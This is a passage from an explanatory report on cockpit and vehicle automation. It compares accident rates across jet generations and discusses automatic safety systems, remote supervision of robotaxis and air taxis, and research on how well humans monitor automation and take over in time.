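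Pilots still have to monitor the flight constantly when the autopilot is on. Goodrich, Nickolaou and Moore compare cars with small aircraft for NASA and General Motors in *Transformational Autonomy and Personal Transportation*. They write that autopilots have followed programmed routes for decades but lack the awareness of their surroundings needed to free pilots from this task. Automatic landing has not replaced pilots either, and it is still the exception sixty years after the Trident's landing at Heathrow.

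### Safer with each generation of jet

Flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built airliners into four generations by their cockpit technology and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each:

| Generation | What was new | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
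|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | Boeing 727, DC-9 | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight computers, terrain warnings | Boeing 757, 767 | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with built-in limits | Airbus A320, Boeing 787 | 0.04 | 2025 |

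The rate for the newest generation is about one-sixtieth of the rate for the first. But the table compares different decades as well as different aircraft. Between the 1970s and the 2020s, engines became more reliable, controllers got better radar, and aircraft gained equipment that warns of other traffic. Airlines also began training crews to question each other and share work, which became standard in the 1980s. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology.

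Generations 3 and 4 make a fairer comparison because both rates cover the same ten years. Generation 4 jets had fatal accidents about a third as often as generation 3 jets. Age, maintenance and the airlines that fly them could still explain part of the difference. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025.

Airbus puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, so that group includes two crashes in which automation repeatedly pushed the nose down. Those two crashes are too few to explain the gap. Generation 3 aircraft made about 14.3 million flights in 2025, and at 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, they would have about two a year, or about 20 in a decade.

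The causes of the accidents are more informative than the totals, because some equipment leaves more control with the pilot than other equipment does. Accidents in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% rarer in generation 3 than in generation 2. Airbus attributes this to better navigation displays and terrain warnings. The improvement therefore came from helping people fly better, since this equipment shows pilots where the ground is but still leaves them to pull up.

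Generation 4 took some authority away from pilots. On these fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer sits between the pilot's controls and the wings and tail. When its protections are working, it limits how steeply the pilot can bank and how close the aircraft can get to a stall. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* provides the best statistical evidence that overruling pilots can save lives. It reports that fatal accidents from loss of control in flight are 91% rarer in generation 4 than in generation 3, and that generation 4 had none in the last ten years.

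This evidence also covers only a narrow use of automation, in which the computer enforces limits while the crew decides where to go. Those protections can drop out when sensors fail, as happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009. No generation in the table has flown passengers without pilots, so we can't use these rates to judge how safe that would be.

Recent progress has not required removing people either. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between the decade ending in 2015 and the one ending in 2025, while airliners continued to fly with two pilots.

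### Machines that take over in an emergency

A collision warning helps only if the pilot follows it. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Russian jet's warning system issued an instruction to climb, but an air traffic controller told the crew to descend. They descended, and so did the cargo crew, who were following their own system's instruction. The jets collided, killing all 71 people on board. If both aircraft had carried out the systems' instructions automatically, they would probably have missed each other. Airbus has since introduced an autopilot function that follows such instructions automatically, though the pilots can disconnect it.

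The US Air Force has gone further with the F-16 fighter. In 2014 it began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which automatically steers the aircraft away from the ground. F-16 pilots can black out in hard turns, which leaves them unable to respond to a warning. They can also lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target until it is too late to avoid the ground.

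The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it started an escape at that moment. When that escape path is about to touch the ground, allowing for a safety margin, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

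The system triggers late by design because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off equipment that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third.

In a 2016 training flight over the United States, a student blacked out in a turn of more than 8g, and his aircraft went into a steep dive at full power. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and flew home. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

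These pilots would almost certainly have died without Auto GCAS, so the rescues are harder to dispute than a trend in accident rates. But its task was unusually simple, because an aircraft about to hit the ground should roll upright and climb whatever has gone wrong. Auto GCAS does not have to find an airport, judge how much fuel is left or decide what to do with a damaged wing. It controls the aircraft for a few seconds, and then a pilot has to take over again.

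Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, has built a system for small aircraft, called Autoland, that takes on more of this work. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on distance, runway length, terrain, weather and fuel. Then it sends out an emergency signal, announces the plan over the radio, and shows the passengers what is happening. It flies to the runway using satellite navigation, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

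The FAA first approved Autoland in 2020, on the single-engine Piper M600. It has since approved the system on more types, most recently the Epic E1000 AX on 30 September 2026. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland For Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*, reports that the approval activates the system on aircraft already delivered as well as on new ones. Passengers on such aircraft often fly with only one pilot, so a machine that can land if that pilot collapses gives them a backup they would otherwise lack.

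Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a King Air 200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, lost cabin pressure. The aircraft carried two pilots and no passengers. Autoland came on automatically, broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but chose to leave the system in control because they did not know what else might go wrong.

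The landing showed that the equipment could bring an aircraft down safely outside a test, but not what would have happened if the system had made a mistake, because two conscious pilots were there to take over. The radio message was also wrong about the pilots' condition, because Autoland had responded to the loss of pressure and had no way to check how they were.

Autoland also depends on controllers and other pilots to clear the way. It can announce where it is going, but it cannot change its plan or wait at a controller's request. Controllers can work around one such aircraft in an emergency, but they could not run a busy airport if every arrival needed the same treatment. For now, Autoland replaces the pilot only for the last half-hour of a flight in an emergency, not from gate to gate.

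### Pilots who crash on purpose

A pilot can also crash an aircraft deliberately. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit during the cruise. The first officer, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain tried to break the door down, and controllers called repeatedly but got no answer. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

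French investigators concluded that Lubitz had acted deliberately. He was mentally ill, and neither he nor the doctors treating him had told the airline. The aircraft had no fault; its autopilot followed his instructions and its terrain warnings sounded before the impact, but nothing on board could overrule him. People who want pilots off the controls argue that training and medical screening cannot entirely remove this danger, and that an aircraft without cockpit controls would give people on board nothing to misuse.

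Such crashes are rare. According to Wilson, suicide accounted for less than 0.3% of 2,758 fatal civil aircraft accidents in the United States over ten years, and none of the suicides involved an airline flight. But airliners now have so few accidents that a single deliberate crash can kill more people than a year of accidents. Airbus excludes suicide and sabotage, so the accident rates in the table above omit these deaths and make pilots look safer than they are.

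The Germanwings crash is also an argument for a second pilot, because Lubitz acted when he was alone in the cockpit. He locked the captain out using a door that airlines had strengthened against hijackers. Leaving one pilot alone in cruise would create the same opportunity on every long flight. The risk of a deliberate crash is therefore a reason to have either two people in the cockpit or none, and a reason against having one person there alone.

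An automatic system like the F-16's might have saved flight 9525 with the pilots still aboard, but only if Lubitz could not switch it off. Designers are wary of building such a system because a faulty sensor could then crash an aircraft even when the crew knew what was wrong. Taking pilots off the aircraft would shift the danger of a malicious insider towards the people who write the software, maintain the aircraft or send it commands from the ground, some of whom might have access to many aircraft at once.

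Official findings do not yet show that Air India flight 171 was another deliberate crash, though people sometimes cite it as one. The Boeing 787 crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. Indian investigators found from the flight recorders that the switches controlling fuel to the two engines went from "run" to "cut-off" one second apart, according to Aviation News Online's *Engine fuel switches cut off before Air India crash, preliminary report finds*. The recorders also captured one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replying that he had not.

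The investigators also considered a mechanical cause. The preliminary report mentioned a 2018 FAA bulletin warning that the locking feature on such fuel control switches could disengage, and Air India had not carried out the inspections the bulletin suggested, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026 the Indian government said that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the crashed aircraft's locking mechanism. They were still examining the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026).

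On 18 November 2026, the government asked India's Supreme Court for another two to three weeks to finish the final report, according to Mehta in *Air India AI 171 Crash*. Until investigators establish who or what moved the switches, the crash cannot count as evidence for or against taking pilots off the controls. Airbus and Boeing have left it out of their accident statistics for the same reason.

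### Going straight to full automation

Acubed, Airbus' innovation centre in Silicon Valley, was developing Vahana, a small electric air taxi that would fly without a pilot. It argued that introducing automation gradually, with a pilot on board as a fallback, would be a mistake, though even people who accept that automation should do more usually prefer that approach. The project's leader, Zach Lovering, sets out the reasoning in the Acubed essay *Why Direct to Autonomy*.

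Lovering describes two gradual ways to reach full automation. A company can keep a fallback pilot and give the software more of the work as it improves, until the pilot has nothing left to do. Or it can automate everything from the start but fly only a few routes that it understands well, and then add more.

The argument is that a fallback pilot's job gets harder as the software gets better. A pilot who has to step in once an hour will stay reasonably alert and in practice. One who has to step in only once in several years will spend those years watching the software work, then have to take over without warning in a situation too strange for the designers to have anticipated. Lovering expects this to be worse in the air than on the road, because pilots encounter fewer hazards that keep them alert.

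Full automation removes the handover. The aircraft doesn't have to determine when to alert a pilot, show what has gone wrong or wait for a response, and the company doesn't have to build and test the displays for this. But full automation also requires tight restrictions. Lovering thought these would be workable for air taxis because they would fly short trips between a small number of landing sites, where the operator could control access and monitor the weather.

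Waymo has taken a similar approach with robotaxis, which operate without a driver to hand over to, in a limited area that the company expands over time. Its low crash rate gives Lovering's argument some support, since it shows that a company can skip the stage in which customers supervise the machine. However, Waymo used safety drivers during testing, so its development still relied on human supervision.

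Lovering comes close to acknowledging a weak point in this argument. He cites the psychologist Raja Parasuraman's view that no designer can foresee everything that might happen in a complex environment. Lovering takes this as a reason not to rely on people for the rare cases, because they will be complacent and out of practice when one arrives. But if designers cannot foresee every case, some of the rare cases will also defeat the software. Removing the pilot avoids the handover problem, but it also leaves the software with no one to hand over to in those cases.

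The choice then depends on whether a bored pilot or software on its own would more often fail to handle a surprise. A single safety pilot who had watched thousands of uneventful flights might do much worse than the five experienced pilots on Qantas flight 32. Restricting the routes helps the software by making surprises less common, but a bird strike or a fire can happen on a short flight too.

Acubed also had commercial reasons to favor removing the pilot. Lovering acknowledges that a safety pilot would raise costs and reduce the useful load, and in a very small aircraft the pilot may take a paying passenger's seat. This doesn't make the reasoning about handovers wrong, but Vahana never tested the idea in passenger service. Its full-size prototype made its test flights with nobody on board, and Airbus ended the project in 2019.

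Even Vahana would have needed human help. Lovering wanted the aircraft to fly, navigate, manage its onboard systems and avoid obstacles on its own. People on the ground would approve flight plans, check that the aircraft was fit to fly, clear the landing area and look after passengers. They would also talk to air traffic control, which Lovering considered hard to automate reliably, and send the aircraft a new path when a controller asked for one.

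## The case for a human who supervises from the ground

Lovering's plan for Vahana took the pilot out of the aircraft but kept people on the ground to talk to controllers and send new flight paths. Some engineers think an arrangement like this is best for both cars and aircraft, even once the software improves. They want software to handle steering and speed, because it reacts in a fraction of a second and doesn't get bored. A person would be available for decisions that need judgement, such as whether a car can use a half-closed road, or where to land when a storm shuts the planned airport.

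Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-passenger air taxi with no pilot on board. Its paper *Creating a New Role in Aviation* assigns frequent and time-critical tasks to the aircraft, and rare and complex ones to a supervisor on the ground.

Ground staff are also easier to relieve than pilots. May Mobility, a self-driving company in Michigan, told Markey that its remote assistants take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work. A tired Waymo assistant can log out, and the system passes the work to someone else. The lone pilots in EASA's experiments had nobody to relieve them. One person on the ground can also serve several vehicles, which is much of the commercial appeal.

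However, a supervisor on the ground knows only what the data link carries. A remote pilot can't smell smoke or feel an engine shaking, and can do nothing if the link fails. So the case for ground supervision depends on what the person must do for the vehicle and how soon.

### From answering questions to commanding aircraft

Companies give the person on the ground very different amounts of authority. The table is ordered from least to most authority, except that the last two rows differ mainly in how many aircraft one person looks after.

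| Design | Who notices a problem | Who decides | Can the vehicle refuse? | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person answers a question (Waymo) | The car's software | The software, using the answer | Yes | The car drives on until it can pull over |
| A person approves or proposes a path (Motional, Zoox, and Waymo in harder cases) | The car's software | The person suggests a path, and the software decides whether to follow it | Yes | The car makes its own way to a safe stop |
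| A person drives at low speed (Tesla, as a last resort) | The software or a passenger | The person | It can deny access, and it caps the speed | Tesla did not tell Markey what happens if the link drops during the manoeuvre |
| A remote pilot commands one aircraft (Joby) | The remote pilot or the aircraft's systems | The remote pilot | Not normally, because controllers rely on it to comply | The aircraft follows a programmed plan |
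| One supervisor oversees several aircraft (Wisk's plan) | The aircraft if it is urgent, otherwise often the supervisor | The aircraft if it is urgent, otherwise the supervisor | Not normally, for the same reason | The aircraft follows a programmed plan |

The entries on refusal and lost links in the two aircraft rows describe normal practice for uncrewed aircraft, not practices specific to Joby or Wisk.

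Waymo's software sends some requests as an extra check, even when it could confidently carry on. Many are simple, such as whether anyone is still in the car or whether the seats are clean. A senior team based in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police.

Motional, another robotaxi developer, has its cars do more of the planning before a person gets involved. When a car meets something unusual, such as odd traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends a remote agent a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The software then checks the surroundings again, and the car stays put if something is in the way. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its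 cars have become better at going around them. These figures are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show how often a car needs help.

The weak point in both designs is that they rely on the software to detect when it needs help. If it misreads a scene with high confidence, it sends no request and nobody on the ground knows. A remote assistant can therefore help when the software is uncertain, but will rarely catch a mistake it makes with high confidence. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitor the fleet, unlike Waymo's assistants, but they too give guidance only when a car requests it.

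The companies say the car can reject bad advice, but this protection is also incomplete. A car can use its sensors to check whether a suggested path is physically clear. It is much less able to check whether the path is legal or what a flagger meant, because those are often the questions it needed help with. Markey's office doubts the companies' assurances for this reason, citing a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

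Tesla's staff have more options. They can change the route, reboot the car's systems, or move the car a short distance forwards or backwards. They can also drive it directly, once the software has checked the connection quality and the vehicle's condition. Tesla allows this so that a car stuck in a dangerous place can move at once instead of waiting for a crew or the emergency services, which is a real benefit because stopping doesn't always make a car safe.

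But an attacker could try to take over a remote steering control. Aurora bans remote driving, so in principle a hacker could not drive one of its trucks either. Tesla relies on encryption and on hardware that confirms an operator's identity. Aurora's approach removes more of the danger, but it requires sending someone out whenever a truck cannot move itself.

A robotaxi that rejects a suggestion can wait by the kerb, but an aircraft that ignored an air traffic controller's instruction could fly into space the controller had given to another aircraft. Losing the link to the ground is also more serious for an aircraft, because it has to finish the flight. Uncrewed aircraft normally carry a programmed plan for this, such as continuing to a particular landing site, so that controllers can predict where they will go. An aircraft that carries passengers without a pilot would therefore have to be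 able to land without help from the ground. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reached much the same conclusion about airliners with one pilot.

### How far a car travels in a quarter of a second

Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its arrival at the operator, or between a command and its effect. Markey asked seven companies for their figures. His office published the results in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026):

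| Company | One-way latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, and 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 from the United States, 250 from the Philippines |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 in the other direction |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure given |

Waymo's numbers are medians, so half of its messages take longer.

A car at 30 mph travels 44 feet per second, so it covers 11 feet during a 250-millisecond delay. Anyone steering remotely faces a delay twice, because the video takes time to reach them and the command takes time to get back to the car.

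| Speed | 150 ms one way | 250 ms one way | 500 ms there and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.2 feet | 3.7 feet | 7.3 feet |
| 30 mph | 6.6 feet | 11 feet | 22 feet |
| 65 mph | 14.3 feet | 23.8 feet | 47.7 feet |

If a child ran into the road in front of a car being driven remotely at 30 mph, a half-second network delay would add 22 feet to the stopping distance. If the driver took another second to react, the car would travel 66 feet in total before the brakes came on. At 65 mph, the half-second delay alone is about three car lengths. The delay also makes steering harder, because a driver who corrects a drift that happened half a second ago may turn too far and then have to correct again.

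Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency is enough to make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's 10 mph limit makes sense because a car at that speed travels less than four and a half feet in 300 milliseconds. But Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows direct remote driving, is also one of the two that gave no latency figure.

Latency matters much less when a person is only answering the car's question, because the car is either stopped or still braking and steering itself while it waits. If a Waymo answer took five seconds in all, including the time an assistant needs to look at the scene, using an assistant in the US instead of the Philippines would save about 0.2 seconds on the round trip, or 4% of the total.

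Markey and Waymo have argued over this difference. Waymo says that physical distance matters less than the route through the network, and that its two American sites have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that the delay from the Philippines is two-thirds longer than from the United States. Both are true, but an extra tenth of a second each way is a weak objection to overseas staff who never drive. The office's objection about qualifications is stronger, because about half of Waymo's assistants hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one, and some of the questions they answer may depend on American road rules. Waymo says it trains them in those rules.

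A remote assistant's answer can be wrong by the time it arrives, because a lane that was clear when the assistant looked may not be clear five seconds later. Most of that delay comes from the person thinking, so a legal limit on network latency would do little to reduce it. There is no federal standard for acceptable latency in remote assistance, but Markey wants a legal limit, along with rules on where assistants work, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. His office has also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate.

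### One operator, many vehicles

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles need human help. Waymo argued that a raw count is of little use for judging its software, because the car resolves most requests itself. Even if that is true, outsiders need the count to judge whether a company has enough staff.

A simple example shows what is at stake. Suppose one assistant serves 40 cars. Each car sends one request an hour on average, at random, and a request takes 30 seconds on average to handle. The assistant is then busy for 40 × 30 seconds, or 20 minutes of every hour. For a queue like this, in which handling times also vary at random, the standard formula for the average wait is:

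average wait = handling time × (share of time busy ÷ share of time free)

With 40 cars, the wait is 30 × (⅓ ÷ ⅔) = 15 seconds. With 80 cars, the assistant is busy two-thirds of the time, and the wait quadruples to 30 × (⅔ ÷ ⅓) = 60 seconds. With 120 cars, the assistant has no free time, and the queue keeps growing.

Now suppose the 40 cars send their requests at the same moment, perhaps because a power cut has turned off the traffic lights. The assistant has no more work than in an ordinary hour, but the last car waits 39 × 30 seconds, or nineteen and a half minutes, and the average wait is almost ten minutes. The formula assumes that cars need help independently of one another, but a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update can affect many cars at once.

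Waymo seems to have more than enough remote assistants for ordinary traffic. In February, its 3,000 cars drove over four million miles a week. At California's rate of one assisted stop for every 200 miles, that would mean about 20,000 assisted stops a week, or two a minute. If each took 30 seconds, they would on average occupy one of the 70 or so assistants on duty.

This rough estimate applies a Californian rate to a national fleet at a different time of year, and it counts only stops at which someone helped. It leaves out the time assistants spend opening requests that the software then resolves, checking the insides of cars and dealing with crashes. But even if the true workload were 20 times as large, 50 of the 70 assistants would be free at an average moment. So the ratio of one person to 43 cars doesn't show how many cars one person can handle at once. Much of the team is probably there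 for busy periods and for when things go wrong.

Sharing assistants across cities helps when only one city has a problem. If 300 cars in one city needed help at once and all 70 assistants were free and qualified to respond, the last car would wait about two minutes. If all 3,000 cars needed help at once, the last car would wait about 21 minutes, slightly longer than in the example with one assistant and 40 cars.

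Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its staff are in real time, and can bring in more people, move work to another centre or offer fewer robotaxis to customers. These precautions are sensible, but offering fewer rides does little to help cars already stuck in the same flood.

Aircraft need a much lower ratio of vehicles to supervisors than robotaxis do because they can't pull over and wait. Wisk wants each supervisor to look after three aircraft. If each aircraft needed the supervisor's full attention for 5% of a flight, at random times, two or more of the three would need it at once about 0.7% of the time. With ten aircraft, that would rise to 8.6%. A thunderstorm over the landing site would again make all of them need help at once. Waiting for help is also more dangerous in the air than on the street because battery time is limited.

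Wisk and NASA connected Wisk's laboratory to a NASA air traffic control simulator and had one supervisor manage three simulated aircraft in controlled airspace, where controllers direct the traffic. According to Aerospace America, Wisk announced after four days of simulations that one person can do this safely. AIN (2026) reports that Wisk considers the one-to-three ratio essential to making air taxis affordable.

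Four days in a simulator can show whether the workload is manageable in the situations the designers chose, but not how a supervisor would perform after months in which almost nothing happened, or in an emergency the designers hadn't anticipated. Wisk also has a strong interest in the result, and it helped write the scenarios and evaluate the results. The company itself wrote in *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* (2025) that supervising several aircraft poses unusual challenges, particularly in managing workload.

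The aircraft is also at an early stage. Its first flight consisted of a vertical take-off, a hover and some stabilised manoeuvres, according to Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026). In November, Wisk opened a landing pad in Hollister, California, where it plans to test landings without GPS, as AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) reports. Several years ago, Wisk announced a plan for each supervisor to manage three aircraft by 2030.

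### The flights of 2026

Joby and Elroy Air tested ground supervision on real aircraft this year. Joby kept a pilot on board as a safeguard, while Elroy Air limited the risk by carrying only cargo, with nobody on board.

Elroy Air flew its Chaparral for a week at Houma-Terrebonne Airport in Louisiana, carrying packages, medical supplies, spare parts and water. The company calls these flights autonomous, while the FAA (2026) calls the aircraft remotely piloted and highly automated. The descriptions are compatible because an aircraft can fly itself while a person on the ground is responsible for it. Controllers handled the Chaparral alongside the airport's other traffic, and Popa reports that its route passed over houses.

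These flights are good evidence that an aircraft with nobody on board can fit into the routine of a working airport. The equipment faced a harder test because there was no safety pilot to take over if the software failed. But the company declined to say how many flights it made, how far they went, or whether the aircraft flew out of its operators' sight, according to AIN's *Elroy Air Flies First Uncrewed Logistics Demonstrations under eIPP* (2026). The last point matters most because a person who can see the aircraft can often tell when it is doing something wrong, even if the data link is slow or has failed. A remote pilot hundreds of miles away doesn't have that check. The Chaparral's first delivery from one place to another, in December 2025, covered only 2.6 miles, although Elroy Air advertises a range of up to 450 miles.

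Joby's Caravan flew much farther, crossing the United States in stages without any control inputs from its safety pilot. It taxied, took off, cruised and landed automatically, with remote supervisors up to 2,323 miles away, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the same type of aircraft flew around Hawaii in 2025, controlled from a ground station in Guam, and that its safety pilot did not need to step in either.

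"No control inputs" describes only the pilot on board. In *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026), Joby explains that the remote pilot is legally in command, updates the flight plan and talks to controllers over the aircraft's own radios. The company says the Caravan rerouted around thunderstorms in real time, but changing the route is part of the remote pilot's job, so it is hard to know how much the software contributed. The trip is therefore better evidence for ground supervision than for an aircraft that needs no human supervision.

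It was also an expensive way to fly a Caravan, because Joby used at least two pilots, one on board and one on the ground, for an aircraft that one pilot can legally fly alone. The savings that make ground supervision attractive will come only when the safety pilot leaves the aircraft and, later, when a remote pilot can supervise more than one aircraft.

In 2022 Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State and a former head of NASA's aviation safety programme, complained that companies were demonstrating their aircraft in controlled airspace with few others around. She wanted proof that automated aircraft could cope with varied traffic (Brinkmann, 2022, *Remote piloting through crowded skies looms large for air taxi developers*). This year's flights partly address her concern. Joby landed at Phoenix Deer Valley, one of the busiest American airports for small aircraft, and Elroy Air describes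 Houma as one of the country's busiest for helicopters.

Neither company has reported an emergency on these trips that would have tested the person on the ground. Joby's aircraft has made more than 400 automated flights, enough to expose common faults but far too few to reveal rare ones. A remote pilot would be most valuable in an emergency like the Qantas engine failure, with dozens of warnings on the screen and good reason to distrust some of them. But that pilot would have to understand the damage through a data link that the same failure might have cut.

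## Whether people can watch automation and step in on time

When automation fails, a second pilot, safety driver or remote pilot has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time. People who want two pilots on board think trained crews usually manage this, while people who want to take pilots off the controls think watching a reliable machine makes anyone worse at it.

Research on this question goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators on long patrols began missing submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force with a clock-like device whose hand moved one step a second around a blank face. About 24 times an hour, at irregular intervals, the hand jumped two steps, and the person watching had to press a key. In the first half-hour, people missed about 15% of the double jumps. Over the next hour and a half, they missed more than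 a quarter. People who rested for half an hour between half-hour spells did not get worse.

Mackworth's test measured only attention. Someone who supervises a machine for years also comes to trust it, gets less practice at the job, and loses track of what it is doing.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make the operator's job harder. In her account, a designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator must then do whatever the designer could not automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

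Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automation. She cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators also stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. And if a computer is used because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time.

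Operators also lose skills and knowledge they don't use. Someone who once made smooth corrections may overshoot after months without practice. Operators also need time to build an up-to-date picture of the process before they take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. An operator who is out of practice then has to take over in unusual conditions, which require more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in.

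Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, but parts of it are too strong. Mackworth's watchers got worse over time, but they still caught almost three-quarters of the signals. Airline crews spend most of each flight monitoring, and their safety record is excellent. So supervised automation can be very safe, and Bainbridge's argument is more useful for explaining the accidents that still happen.

Bainbridge pointed out that designers make mistakes too, and she wanted computers to support operators who stayed involved in the work rather than replace them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that engineers treat variation in how people work as a problem to control, even though training, procedures and automation depend on that variation. Holbrook's research at NASA suggests a similar conclusion.

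Bainbridge also advised designers to make shutdown automatic when it is simple and cheap. If the process must keep going, as an aircraft in flight must, a person can take over provided there are several minutes to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. If designers cannot make that response reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

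### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. They flew with the autopilot on, then with less and less automation. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight.

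The 16 pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound, even though few of them regularly practised without aids. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles. Without the flight computer and its map, only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum safe height.

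The researchers then switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and made some instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When every airspeed display was wrong, 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Eight pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, but the other eight each set off between four and 13. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

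With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, though with only 16 pilots the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation doesn't show that mind-wandering caused the errors, because weaker pilots may daydream more.

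The copilot in these tests worked for the researchers and was told not to point out problems. A normal crew would probably have caught some of the mistakes, so the results better reflect how a lone pilot would cope. They may also overstate how well future pilots would cope, because all 16 pilots had learned to fly on instruments by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have such skills to rely on.

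### Seconds at the wheel

Drivers usually have less time to step in than pilots do. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. In a typical experiment, a car drove itself in a simulator, often while the driver read or used a phone. Then an alarm sounded or a hazard appeared, and the researchers measured how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button.

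Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the automation, in which time a car at 65 mph travels about 260 feet. Averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when they could hear the alarm than when they could only see it, and they were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first.

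The effect of repetition suggests that real drivers would be slower than the volunteers in these experiments. Volunteers expect something to happen, while a safety driver may have gone weeks without needing to act. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. But drivers took longer when they had more time, so some of the slower averages reflect people looking around before they acted.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Emergencies may cause both hurried reactions and crashes, so this doesn't prove that drivers would be safer if they waited. But a driver can take the wheel within three seconds and still not know how to respond. The evidence on urgency is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that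 drivers took over faster in urgent situations, while the other review linked urgent requests to takeover times 37% longer.

### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 took over at once, but the aircraft still crashed. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two copilots at the controls. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

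At 2:10:05 in the morning, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying took control and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds later, his colleague said they had lost the airspeed readings. The colleague noticed that they were climbing and told him several times to descend, but he did not lower the nose enough. At 2:10:51, a continuous stall warning began. Pilots learn to respond by lowering the nose, but he kept raising it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.

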